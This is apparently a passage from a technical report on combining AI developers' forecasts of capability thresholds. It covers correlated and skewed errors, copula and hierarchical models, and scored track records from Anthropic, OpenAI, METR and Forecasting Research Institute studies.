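Suppose everyone at the company predicts that thresholds will be reached in half the time they actually take. This is a bias if it recurs from one question to the next. Correlated noise also affects everyone, but its direction varies between questions, since a lucky training run may make all the staff too optimistic about one threshold and a failed run may make them too pessimistic about another. Given enough past questions, a forecaster could estimate the bias and correct for it, while the noise would average out. Polling more people about a single threshold reduces neither the bias nor the correlated noise.

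Adding developers can make an uncorrected bias more harmful, because the forecaster trusts their average more. Suppose the true b is −0.3 and the forecaster assumes 0. With one developer's report, the forecaster's median is 3.1 years when it should be 3.5. With sixteen reports treated as independent, the median is 2.1 years when it should be 2.8, and the 10–90% range is only 1.5 to 3.0 years.

A forecaster who is unsure about a bias that all the staff share should add the variance of that bias, τ², after averaging the reports. If τ and ρ are both 0.5, the sixteen reports give a median of 3.4 years and a range of 1.6 to 7.4 years. A single developer's report gave a range of 1.5 to 8.3 years under the same uncertainty, so the other fifteen interviews narrow the forecast very little.

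### When some developers know more than others

The calculations so far treat all the developers as equally accurate. Robert Winkler's *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981) presents a more general model, in which experts can have different variances and each pair can have its own correlation. For two unbiased estimates, A and B, with variances v_A and v_B and covariance c, the best weight on A is

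(v_B − c) / (v_A + v_B − 2c)

and B gets the rest. B's weight is negative whenever c is larger than v_A, which happens when ρ exceeds the ratio of A's standard deviation to B's.

Suppose a senior researcher's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, a new colleague's have a standard deviation of 1.0, and the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.8. The researcher says 2 years and the colleague says 1 year. The weights are 1.33 and −0.33, so the combined estimate is 2.5 years, which is later than either of them said.

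This follows from the assumptions, although it looks absurd. Whatever misleads the senior researcher usually misleads her colleague in the same direction, and on average 1.6 times as far. The colleague's even earlier date suggests that something has made both dates too early, so the forecaster moves the researcher's date later.

The result depends heavily on ρ. If ρ were 0.4, both weights would be positive and the combined estimate would be 1.9 years. A group of sixteen has 120 pairwise correlations, which the forecaster would have to estimate from a few seed questions. With fewer than seventeen questions, the matrix of estimated covariances has no inverse, so the formula gives no answer. Save (2025) notes in *Decoupled Copula Models* that studies often have fewer than 15. Kahn adds that the estimated weights are sensitive to experts who give nearly the same answers, as close colleagues are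 likely to do. For a group of developers, it is usually safer to assume the same ρ for every pair and give nobody a negative weight.

### Counting the same evidence twice

As with a single developer, the forecaster counts public benchmark trends twice if the prior already includes them and staff also based their dates on them. Robert Clemen's *Combining Overlapping Information* (1987) analyses experts whose opinions are dependent because they share information.

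In Kahn's log-odds model, the cure is a correction that he says authors often leave out. For n independent, calibrated and unbiased experts, the combined log-odds are

(1 − n) × L₀ + the sum of the experts' log-odds

where L₀ is again the baseline. If the baseline is 30% and all sixteen developers repeat it, the forecast stays at 30%. Without the first term, the forecaster would add up sixteen copies of the baseline and conclude that the chance of a crossing was about 1 in 770,000.

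For dates, the forecaster can treat the prior as one more estimate, give it a correlation with the staff's average, and apply the formula for two estimates. In the running example with ρ at 0.5, suppose the forecaster's error and the error in the staff's average also have a correlation of 0.5, because both rely on the same trends. The median stays at 3.3 years, but the range widens from 1.6–6.7 to 1.4–7.9 years. The chance of a crossing within a year rises from 1.7% to 4%, about the same as under the prior.

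Repeated polls of the same people cause a similar error. A company might ask its sixteen developers every week for twelve weeks and get an average of about 2 years each time. If the forecaster treats every poll as new evidence, the range shrinks to 2.1–3.7 years, narrower than for sixteen independent experts asked once. But the later polls show only that the developers have not changed their minds.

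The forecaster should go back to the original prior and replace each person's old answer with the new one. If the average falls from 2 years to 1, the organiser should find out what changed. A new internal result is fresh evidence, but it counts as one piece of evidence even if sixteen people changed their answers because of it.

### Copulas: keeping each developer's own distribution

A developer may think that AI will cross a threshold within a year if a new training method works, and otherwise not for a decade. Her distribution has two humps, and a bell curve would put much of its probability in the gap between them. In *Copula models for aggregating expert opinions*, Jouini and Clemen (1996) keep such distributions and allow for correlation between experts by using a copula, a function that combines separate distributions into a joint one. The forecaster describes each expert's bias and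 precision in that expert's distribution, and the dependence between experts in the copula.

Save sets out the result. If the forecaster starts with a flat prior, the posterior at each value of θ is proportional to

copula[1 − F₁(θ), …, 1 − Fₙ(θ)] × f₁(θ) × … × fₙ(θ)

Here fᵢ is expert i's density, and Fᵢ(θ) is the probability she gives to values below θ. If the experts are independent, the copula equals 1 everywhere, so the forecaster multiplies the densities.

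Jouini and Clemen also suggest a way to judge the strength of the dependence without any data. Someone who knows the experts imagines two of them answering two questions. What is the probability, p, that both experts' errors are higher on the second question than on the first, or that both are lower? For independent experts, p is 50%. If the errors follow bell curves, the answer converts to a correlation:

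ρ = sin[π × (p − ½)]

An organiser who answers "two in three" is assuming a ρ of 0.5, and one who answers "three in four" is assuming 0.71. Such a frequency is easier to think about than a correlation coefficient, but it is still a guess.

Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, warn that the model is dangerous in the tails, because if one expert gives a value zero probability, the combined forecast does too. If one developer ruled out a crossing this year, the combined forecast would also rule it out, even if fifteen others thought it possible. When Kallen and Cooke tried the copula on eight experts' judgements about how material released in a nuclear accident disperses, its forecasts were narrow and very badly calibrated, scoring 0.0001 on a scale where 1 is the best.

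### Grouping people by team or company

A single ρ is also too simple, because judgements are probably more correlated within a team than between teams. Suppose the correlation is 0.7 within a team and 0.3 between teams. Sixteen people from one team then count as 1.4 independent experts, while four people from four different teams count as 2.1. An organiser with time for only a few interviews should therefore spread them across teams.

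Asking people at other companies may help more. If the correlation between the errors of people at different companies were 0.1, four of them would count as 3.1 independent forecasters. They would know less about the model, but even if that doubled the variance of their errors, the four would count as 1.5 independent insiders, slightly more than the sixteen teammates.

Hierarchical models account for these groups. In the model by Wilson and colleagues, each expert's answer scatters around a value for her group, and the groups' values scatter around an overall value. The forecaster can group experts by background or by the reasons they give. The variance of the combined forecast does not shrink to zero, however many experts take part.

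Accounting for groups of experts who reason alike can change the answer as well as its precision. Wilson and colleagues simulate ten experts' probabilities that a pump would fail in a flash flood, in an example modelled on a real workshop. Eight experts with one line of reasoning average 41%, and two with another average 10%. A plain average of all ten is 35%. The hierarchical model gives 30%, closer to an equal weighting of the two lines of reasoning, because it treats the eight as partly repeating each other. At an AI company, this would stop a large team that built a model from outvoting a small team that tests it just by having more members.

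### What past panels show about ρ

No published study has measured error correlation among AI developers. The best evidence comes from expert panels in other fields, many run by Delft University of Technology, that answered seed questions. Kallen and Cooke recorded whether each expert's median was above or below the true value, then calculated how strongly the direction of error was correlated between experts. The average correlation was 0.55 for eight dispersion experts and 0.32 for five property investment managers forecasting office rents.

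These figures use only the direction of each error, not its size. If the errors follow bell curves centred on the truth, the figures correspond to a ρ of about 0.76 for the eight dispersion experts and 0.48 for the five managers. The eight experts would then count as 1.3 independent experts and the five managers as 1.7.

The eight experts on the dispersion panel also shared a bias, as each guessed too low more often than too high. All eight missed on the same side on 10 of the 23 questions. Experts who guessed low just as often but erred independently would be expected to do this less than once.

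Kallen and Cooke could reject independence between experts in only about half of their panels, which they thought was weaker evidence of dependence than many people would have expected. But a test based on few seed questions can easily miss a real correlation. The test rejected independence in ten of the eleven panels with at least 19 seed questions, and in two of the fifteen with fewer. In *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts*, Wilson (2017) analysed the whole Delft database and found that in studies where experts' judgements were correlated, models that included the correlation forecast better.

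Save got a less encouraging result from 47 later studies. He fitted dependence models to all but one of each study's questions and tested them on the one left out. A version of the copula used by Jouini and Clemen fitted the experts' errors better than an assumption of independence in 44% of tests and worse in 56%. A more cautious method that ignored weak correlations did better than independence more often than it did worse. But Save found no clear advantage for any of the dependence models, and correcting each expert's bias helped more.

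The most likely explanation is that a dozen questions are too few to estimate the correlations, so the models fit noise in the data. This is a reason to set ρ by judgement and publish the forecast for several values of ρ, rather than set it to zero. Zero is also a guess, and an implausible one for close colleagues.

### Why agreement among staff does not measure ρ

We cannot estimate ρ from how closely the developers agree, because the spread of their answers reflects only the part of the error that they do not share. If they all make the same mistake, every answer shifts by the same amount and the spread does not change.

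In *Analysis of Correlated Expert Judgments from Extended Pairwise Comparisons*, Merrick, van Dorp and Singh asked eight ferry captains at one employer to compare the risk of collision in pairs of situations. The estimated correlations between the captains' errors ran from −0.59 to 0.68, and allowing for them nearly halved the width of one forecast interval. But nobody knew the true risks, so the study measured each captain's errors against the answer that best fitted the whole group. If all eight had overestimated the danger from navy ships, the fitted answer would have included that mistake and the correlations would not have shown it.

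For AI developers, the difference can be very large. Suppose the sixteen log-medians average log 2 as before, but with a standard deviation of only 0.3. If the developers are independent and each is very accurate, with v equal to 0.09, the posterior range is 2.5 to 3.0 years. If v is instead 1.17, as in the running example, and ρ is 0.92, the range is 1.5 to 7.8 years.

The sixteen answers are equally likely to cluster this tightly in both cases, so the cluster gives the forecaster no reason to prefer one explanation to the other. To tell them apart, she needs the same people's answers to enough seed questions to see whether they tend to be wrong together.

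## What if developers' errors are lopsided?

The forecasts so far have mostly used bell curves for developers' errors. Under a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, a developer is as likely to name half the true wait as double it, once the forecaster has removed the developer's average bias. But if a developer usually misses by a few months in either direction and occasionally names only a fifth of the true wait, her errors are skewed, and a bell curve will give the wrong probability of a very early or very late crossing.

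### Skew in beliefs, in answers and in errors

A developer's own distribution can be skewed. She might give a 10% chance that AI will cross the threshold within one year, 50% within two and 90% within ten. Her median time is twice her early one, but her late time is five times the median. This skew is a belief about AI that may be right. If she is calibrated, it also describes her errors, but we can't tell from her report alone whether she is.

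Skew also depends on the scale. The developer in the first section, who said six months, two years and eight years, has a distribution that is lopsided in years but symmetric on a logarithmic scale. The errors in this section are lopsided even on the logarithmic scale.

A group's answers can also be skewed. Suppose seven developers say 1, 1.5, 2, 2, 2.5, 3 and 30 years. The mean is 6.0 years, the geometric mean (the average on the logarithmic scale) is 2.8 and the median is 2.0. Without the 30, the mean would be 2.0, the geometric mean would be 1.9 and the median would still be 2.0.

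The long tail on the late side doesn't show that developers' biggest errors are late ones. The answers would have the same tail if the crossing really took 30 years, in which case the seventh developer would be right and the other six would be early by factors of 10 to 30. Francis Galton, who studied a competition to guess the weight of an ox, could measure the errors because the organisers weighed the meat. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (2014) describes how the low guesses missed by more than the high ones.

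Only the skew of errors around the truth, including any mistake that all the colleagues share, belongs in the likelihood model.

### Skewed answers in the AI Impacts survey

The 2023 AI Impacts survey of AI researchers in general shows how skewed raw answers can be. Respondents estimated the number of years until there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation. The median answer in Adamczewski's tables is 70 years, but the mean is about 784,000 years because some people typed enormous numbers.

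Much of the skew in the rest of the answers comes from using a linear scale. The 15th percentile was 20 years and the 85th was 200. The median was 3.5 times the 15th percentile, and the 85th percentile was 2.9 times the median, so the middle of the group is nearly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, although the largest answers are still far from it.

Probabilities can't grow without limit like this, but they bunch up at 0% and 100%. Answers about whether machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2033 had a tail of high probabilities. Answers for 2073 skewed the other way, with a tail of low probabilities and more than a quarter of respondents saying 100%. A company that asks about the next twelve months could likewise get a tail of high answers just because most staff are close to 0%.

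Adamczewski also found polarised opinion about the automation of all occupations. In the curves fitted to people's answers, one large cluster put the chance of it happening by 2100 near zero and another near 100%, so an average of 50% would describe hardly any of them. Answers to the question about all tasks, which differs mainly in wording, were less polarised.

### Fitting a curve to three dates

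Wilson and colleagues note that experts give three quantiles in all the common elicitation methods. An analyst has to draw a curve through an expert's answers to find the chance that the threshold is crossed by any other date.

The AI Impacts team used the gamma distribution, a right-skewed curve for quantities that cannot be negative. It has two adjustable numbers, so it can match any two of a respondent's points but usually not all three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%, which cut the chance of a longer wait from 10% to 0.02%.

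Adamczewski blames the poor fits partly on the loss function, the formula that scores how badly a curve fits. The team had used the squared difference between stated and fitted probabilities, which makes moving 90% to 99.98% about as bad as moving 50% to 60%. He prefers the log loss:

−Σ [p × ln q + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)]

Here p is the stated probability and q is the fitted one. The excess log loss over a perfect fit is more than 25 times as large for the first mistake as for the second. He estimates that squared error gave extremely poor fits for over 15% of the data. In the worst fits, the curve missed the 10% or the 90% point, but never the 50% point.

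Yet the combined forecast hardly changed when he switched to the log loss, to other standard curves or to his own proprietary curves, which pass through all three points. He suggests this is because most of the individual fits were acceptable, though he does not fully understand why the effect was so small. A company with sixteen developers has fewer good fits to dilute the bad ones. If its decision depends on the chance of crossing the threshold within a year, a curve that misses one developer's 10% date could matter.

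Adamczewski knew of no standard three-parameter curve that could match any three points. Hadlock and Bickel's *Johnson Quantile-Parameterized Distributions* provides a family of curves that can match 10%, 50% and 90% dates exactly, as long as the analyst also sets the distribution's bounds.

Another option is the metalog, a flexible curve that the analyst computes from the quantiles. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) fitted curves to forecasts by AI researchers and the American public of when AI will have subjective experiences. They tried the metalog first, and it came within a year of every stated point for 66% of respondents. They tried three other kinds of curve for the rest, but none of the curves worked for 9%. One of the fallbacks had twelve parameters for three answers, so very different curves could have fitted the same person's answers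 equally well.

A metalog can also fail to be a valid distribution, because its cumulative probability may fall as the date gets later. *The QFlex Distribution* proposes an alternative that avoids this under simple conditions.

Curves that fit a developer's quartiles exactly can still have very different tails. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008) shows this with a normal curve, a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom and a Cauchy distribution that share the same median and quartiles. Suppose a developer gives a 25% chance of a crossing within one year, 50% within two and 75% within four. When fitted to the logarithm of time, the normal curve implies a 0.1% chance within a month, the t-distribution 1% and the Cauchy 7%. If the company needs to know that probability, it should ask her for it directly.

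### From lopsided errors to a forecast

The simplest lopsided error model joins halves of two different bell curves at their peaks. Statisticians call it the split-normal or two-piece normal distribution. Wallis (2014), in *The Two-Piece Normal, Binormal, or Double Gaussian Distribution*, traces it to a posthumous 1897 book by Gustav Fechner.

As before, m is the logarithm of the developer's date and θ the logarithm of the true wait. Her error is e = m − θ, which is negative if she is too early. Its density is proportional to

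exp(−e² / 2σ_E²) if e is below zero, and exp(−e² / 2σ_L²) if e is above zero

where σ_E is the scale of her early errors and σ_L the scale of her late ones. If σ_E is 1.0 and σ_L is 0.4, she is too early 1.0/1.4, or 71%, of the time, because the probability on each side is proportional to its scale.

The developer says 2 years. To isolate the effect of the developer's errors, the forecaster starts with a flat prior on the natural logarithm of the wait, which favours no date. If the errors on that scale follow a symmetric bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7, the forecaster's median is 2.0 years and the 10–90% range is 0.8 to 4.9 years.

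With the lopsided errors, the long tail changes sides. A report that is far too early means a truth that is far later than the report, so the forecast gets a long late tail. Wallis's formula for the median gives a distance above the report of

σ_E × Φ⁻¹[1 − (σ_E + σ_L) / 4σ_E] = 1.0 × Φ⁻¹(0.65) = 0.385

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Multiplying 2 years by e^0.385 gives a median of 2.9 years, and the range becomes 1.4 to 8.7 years.

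| Developer's errors | Median | 10–90% range | Chance within 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (0.7 both ways) | 2.0 years | 0.8–4.9 years | 16% |
| Early errors larger (1.0 early, 0.4 late) | 2.9 years | 1.4–8.7 years | 2.4% |
| Late errors larger (0.4 early, 1.0 late) | 1.4 years | 0.5–2.9 years | 35% |
| Direction unknown (half of each) | 2.0 years | 0.7–5.9 years | 19% |

An informative prior reduces the effect. If the forecaster starts from the earlier prior of 4 years, with a standard deviation of 0.8, the median is 2.7 years assuming even errors and 3.2 years assuming larger early errors.

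Much of the change comes from ordinary bias. With scales of 1.0 and 0.4, the average error is √(2/π) × (0.4 − 1.0), or −0.48. A forecaster who corrected for this bias but kept a bell curve with the same variance would get a median of 3.2 years and a range of 1.3 to 8.2, close to the lopsided result. The two models differ more in the tails. The chance of a crossing within six months is 0.5% under the shifted bell curve and 0.015% under the split one.

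A forecaster should not make both corrections in full. Subtracting the average error and then applying the lopsided curve would correct twice for the same bias toward early dates and move the median out to 4.7 years.

### Which way might developers' errors lean?

Optimism probably leads developers to predict dates that are too early. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field, and hiring at frontier AI companies probably favours optimists too. This could produce a long tail of forecasts that are far too early, as well as a steady bias. A developer who expects a new method to work may predict the date to within a few months if it does, but be a decade too early if it doesn't.

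Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from frontier companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that AI research would become self-reinforcing and grow explosively. This fits the idea that developers tend to predict capabilities too early, but the academics could be the ones who are wrong.

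Dreksler and colleagues found a similar pattern among AI researchers. Those who used generative AI more than once a day gave a median date of 2043 for AI with experiences of its own, compared with 2050 for weekly users and 2088 for people who had tried it and stopped. The last group had only 27 people, and the question is very different from one about automated research. Heavy use may make people expect faster progress, or people who expect fast progress may use AI more.

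Developers face the opposite pressure when a company uses a survey to rule out a threshold. The wording and follow-ups of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 survey could have nudged staff towards reassuring answers. If developers feel the same pressure when they name dates, their largest errors could come from putting a crossing years away when it is close. In the table, this assumption raises the chance of a crossing within a year from 2.4% to 35%.

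The same developer may give dates that are too early when she predicts AI progress in general and too late when her answer could delay her own team's model, so a forecaster shouldn't assume the errors skew the same way on both kinds of question. Giving each direction a 50% chance brings the median back to 2.0 years, but the range is wider than with symmetric errors.

### Choosing an error model

| Model | Suits | What the forecaster needs |
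|---|---|---|
| Split-normal or skew-normal | Errors that run further in one direction | Dozens of seed questions, or an assumed ratio of the two scales |
| Student-t | Rare, very large errors in either direction | Enough past answers to see how common large errors are |
| Mixture | Answers of recognisably different sorts | Follow-up interviews that show how many there are of each |
| Metalog | One developer's oddly shaped forecast | Three or more of her quantiles |
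| Separate chance of "never" | Thresholds that AI may never cross | A direct question about it |

The skew-normal has a smooth peak and treats a developer's error as an ordinary symmetric error plus a bias that varies in size but always goes in the same direction, as bias from enthusiasm might. In practice it gives similar answers to the split-normal, which is easier to calculate.

Neither handles outliers well. Karl Pearson complained in 1905 that the split-normal's skew fixes how heavy its tails are, and Wallis gives limits on that heaviness that are not far from an ordinary bell curve's. *Flexible modelling in statistics* (2014) reviews alternatives that join halves of heavier-tailed curves. *Bayesian Modal Regression for Forecast Combinations* (2025) uses one of these, the asymmetric Laplace distribution, as a likelihood for combining forecasts.

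A Student-t model allows for occasional huge errors without assuming which way they go. Suppose the seven developers who said 1 to 30 years err independently, with a scale of 0.4 and three degrees of freedom. The most probable wait is then 2.0 years, compared with 2.8 years, the geometric mean, under a bell curve. The 30-year answer gets about a sixteenth of the weight of each 2-year answer. This is sensible if the developer who gave it made a mistake, but it means her answer is nearly ignored even if she alone has noticed a real obstacle.

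A mixture is better when the forecaster can say what might have gone wrong. Suppose nine in ten developers understand the question and have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the tenth misreads it and has errors with a standard deviation of 2.0. If the true wait is about 2 years, an answer of 30 years is almost certainly a misreading and an answer of 5 years has about a 12% chance of being one, so the organiser knows whom to ask again.

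*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) fits a curve to each expert's quantiles. For each simulated case, it then draws all the values from a single expert. This preserves disagreements between experts and keeps each expert's estimates together, but it doesn't correct for the possibility that all the experts are wrong.

The choice of curve also limits which forecasts we can represent. *Asymmetric Errors* (2024) gives the largest asymmetry a split-normal can have. If a developer's 10% date is one year away and her 50% date is two, a split-normal on the logarithmic scale can't put her 90% date beyond about 6.8 years, so it can't fit the developer who said ten. A three-parameter metalog can put it as late as 64 years, but we learn nothing about her errors by fitting her forecast more closely.

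### Leaving room for "never"

Some people may give a late date because they believe AI will never cross the threshold. Dreksler and colleagues asked separately for the probability that it never will, and AI researchers gave a median of 10% and a mean of 29%. Respondents who had to name years for fixed probabilities could not answer "never", and the survey team thinks this may have made their dates too early.

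Suppose a developer sees a 20% chance that no model will ever cross the threshold, and otherwise expects a crossing in six months to eight years, with a median of two. Her overall probability reaches 50% only after 2.8 years and never reaches 90%. If a form requires a 90% date, she will probably leave out the 20% chance and answer 0.5, 2 and 8 years.

To update on a developer's dates, a forecaster also needs to know how often developers would give such dates for a threshold that AI never crosses. Seed questions with known dates can't show this. A company's closest evidence is its record of predictions about internal projects it later abandoned.

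### When to vary the skew instead of estimating it

Skew takes far more data to measure than bias. *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024) warns that skew is hard to estimate precisely from economic forecasts, which are much more plentiful than developers' forecasts. *Predicting Inflation* (2010) fitted a split-normal distribution to American inflation using a moving window of 40 quarters. A forecaster whose errors have a scale of 1.0 on one side and 0.4 on the other would need to answer about 63 seed questions for the measured skew to be twice its standard error.

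The five milestones in the earlier example show the difficulty. The developer predicted three of them much too early and two slightly too late, which looks like skew. But a symmetric curve with a bias of −0.29 fits her errors almost exactly as well as a split-normal with no shift. If she then predicts 2 years, the symmetric curve gives a median of 2.7 years and the split-normal gives 2.5.

The record may also leave out the milestones she predicted far too early, because an organiser can't score a milestone that the company hasn't reached. Suppose she had predicted that the company would reach a sixth milestone in 4 months, and it still hadn't after 14. Her logarithmic error on it is already −1.25 and will become more negative the longer the milestone takes. Including it at that value moves her average error from −0.29 to −0.45. The organiser should therefore keep overdue predictions in the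 record and treat the time elapsed so far as a minimum for the actual time.

With so few data, it is better to set the scales in advance, as with b and k, and publish the forecast for each direction of skew. In the first three rows of the earlier table, the chance of a crossing within a year is 16%, 2.4% and 35%. A company that adds safeguards when the chance reaches 2% would add them in all three cases, so it doesn't need to know which way its staff lean. If the safeguards cost five times as much and the company waited until the chance reached 10%, it would add them in two of the cases but not in the one where early errors are larger. The company would then benefit from finding out which way its staff have erred before.

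## How accurate have developers and other experts been?

No AI company appears to have published a scored record of its staff's forecasts, so a forecaster who needs values for a developer's bias (b) and overconfidence (k) has to estimate them from data on similar people. These include company leaders, who make dated predictions in public; programmers who use AI, whom METR has timed; and AI researchers and professional forecasters, who have answered many questions about AI whose answers we now know.

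Older predictions are not much help. Sarma and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's analysis of 95 predictions of when advanced AI would arrive, which found that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". Most of those predictions were informal and had vague targets. Sarma and colleagues warn that a forecaster can be well calibrated on short, precise questions, such as whether a model will pass 90% on a named test by next year, but badly calibrated on when AI will match human abilities in general.

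### Company leaders' public deadlines

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in "three to six months", and that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all code. Seven months later Ryan Greenblatt scored the forecast in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* He charitably assumed that Amodei meant Anthropic's own code. He took the range to imply a median of about 4.5 months and a 65% chance that AI would reach 90% within six months.

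Greenblatt judged that the forecast was wrong. He understood from public remarks and private conversations with staff that AI was writing about half of the code that Anthropic's engineers merged into the company's shared codebase, although a few teams had reached 90%. He expected the true wait to be 9 to 15 months.

Anthropic's later figures suggest the long end of that range. A company spokesperson put the share at 70% to 90% in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026), and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put it at more than 80% in May, fourteen months after the forecast. If the company had still not reached 90% by then, Amodei's median was less than a third of the true wait, a log error below −1.1. If the true wait was nine months, his median was half of it, a log error of −0.7.

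Others reached very different verdicts on the forecast. In autumn 2025, Amodei told the head of Salesforce that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this applied to many teams but not uniformly. The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, which gave the forecast an F. A year after the forecast, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) guessed that AI was by then writing at least 90% of all new lines of code, but gave no count. Fortune reports a study in the journal *Science* which found that AI had written only about 29% of American Python functions on the code-sharing site GitHub. In a forum discussion titled *Dario Amodei*, one contributor called the forecast false, arguing that the number of lines is the wrong thing to measure.

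Amodei's forecast had a number and a date, but people still disagreed about whether it came true because he had not said whose code he meant or how to count it. Other leaders have been vaguer. Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta predicting that AI would do "probably … maybe half the development" on one project within a year, a forecast that nobody outside Meta can score.

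OpenAI appears to have met its deadline for building an intern-level AI research assistant. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that it was "plausible" the company would have one by September 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

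Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. That does not refute the claim, since human interns also need help. But OpenAI chose the target, built the system, wrote the definition and judged the result. If we accept its verdict, the log error is zero. We still cannot tell how much of that accuracy came from foresight and how much from OpenAI working towards its own deadline and interpreting what counted as meeting it. We also cannot use the forecast to assess calibration, because "plausible" could mean 30% or 80%.

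Leaders' forecasts are also a poor guide to what their staff think, because leaders speak to investors and customers. Greenblatt points out that Amodei has an incentive to make AI progress look fast. Evidence from ordinary employees is scarcer. In April 2023 Conjecture, an AI start-up, asked its staff when artificial general intelligence would arrive, and eighteen gave dates, most of them 2030 or 2035. The forecasting site Metaculus showed 2031 at the time, and Conjecture thought its staff had probably anchored on that figure. If so, their errors will be strongly correlated, though it is too early to score their answers.

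### Judging what AI does for one's own work

The best-known test of whether programmers can judge how much AI helps them is METR's 2025 trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). The 16 participants were open-source programmers, not AI company staff, and had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

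The tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%. The researchers also asked outside experts to predict the result, giving them details of the design and paying them for accuracy.

| Who estimated | Change in time they expected or perceived | Overstatement of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers, before the tasks | −24% | 57% |
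| Programmers, after the study | −20% | 49% |
| Machine-learning experts | −38% | 92% |
| Economists | −39% | 95% |
| Measured result | +19% | |

The last column divides the measured time by each estimate. For example, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but the programmers thought it had taken 80, which gives a ratio of 1.49. The machine-learning group included academics as well as staff from frontier AI companies, so its error doesn't measure the accuracy of developer staff alone. Still, the experts' estimates were less accurate than those of the programmers doing the work, and weeks of experience reduced the programmers' error only slightly.

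The trial tested early-2025 tools on people who knew their code unusually well, and it is now out of date. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. This time the returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

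METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and people who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long each task took. The experiment therefore cannot show whether programmers still overstate the benefit. But the estimate for the returning programmers, a saving of 18%, is close to the 20% saving that the group wrongly perceived a year earlier.

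In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, about a third of them academics and PhD students. It asked about both the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in value, depending on how the question was worded.

METR looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two more. A fifth seemed to have AI agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought this was better described as more output than as more valuable output. It could not judge the other two.

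METR's own staff gave the lowest figures of any group, and METR offers four possible reasons. Because they know about the 2025 trial, they may have corrected their answers towards the truth, or corrected them too far. Their tasks may differ from other groups', or they may be less free to switch to the kind of work where AI helps most. METR leans weakly towards thinking its staff's figures are closer to the truth.

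A company could test part of this by telling a random half of its staff about the 2025 trial before asking them all about uplift. If that half gave lower estimates than the rest, METR's staff may differ because of what they had read, not only because of their work. The company would still need timed tasks to find out which half was right.

Anthropic expected the true gain from Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 to be "somewhat lower" than the fourfold median that 130 of its research staff had reported, but did not say how much lower.

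### Experts expected too little from AI on tests

AI researchers and professional forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake when predicting how well future models will do. The clearest evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that the two groups had given to what actually happened on four AI questions:

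| Outcome | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

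If the four outcomes were independent, they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But all four came from the same unexpected improvement in language models. If we count them as one outcome, the ratio is about 2.8.

The institute's expert panel later made similar errors. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best model's score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

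Taken literally, this result means the median expert was wrong by almost five years. However, a reader of that post pointed out that the test had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them. A score of five out of 15 has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so luck could account for much of the jump.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes four times out of five. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. In under three weeks, the record had risen almost nine tenths of the way to the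 median expert's year-end forecast, measured on a logarithmic scale.

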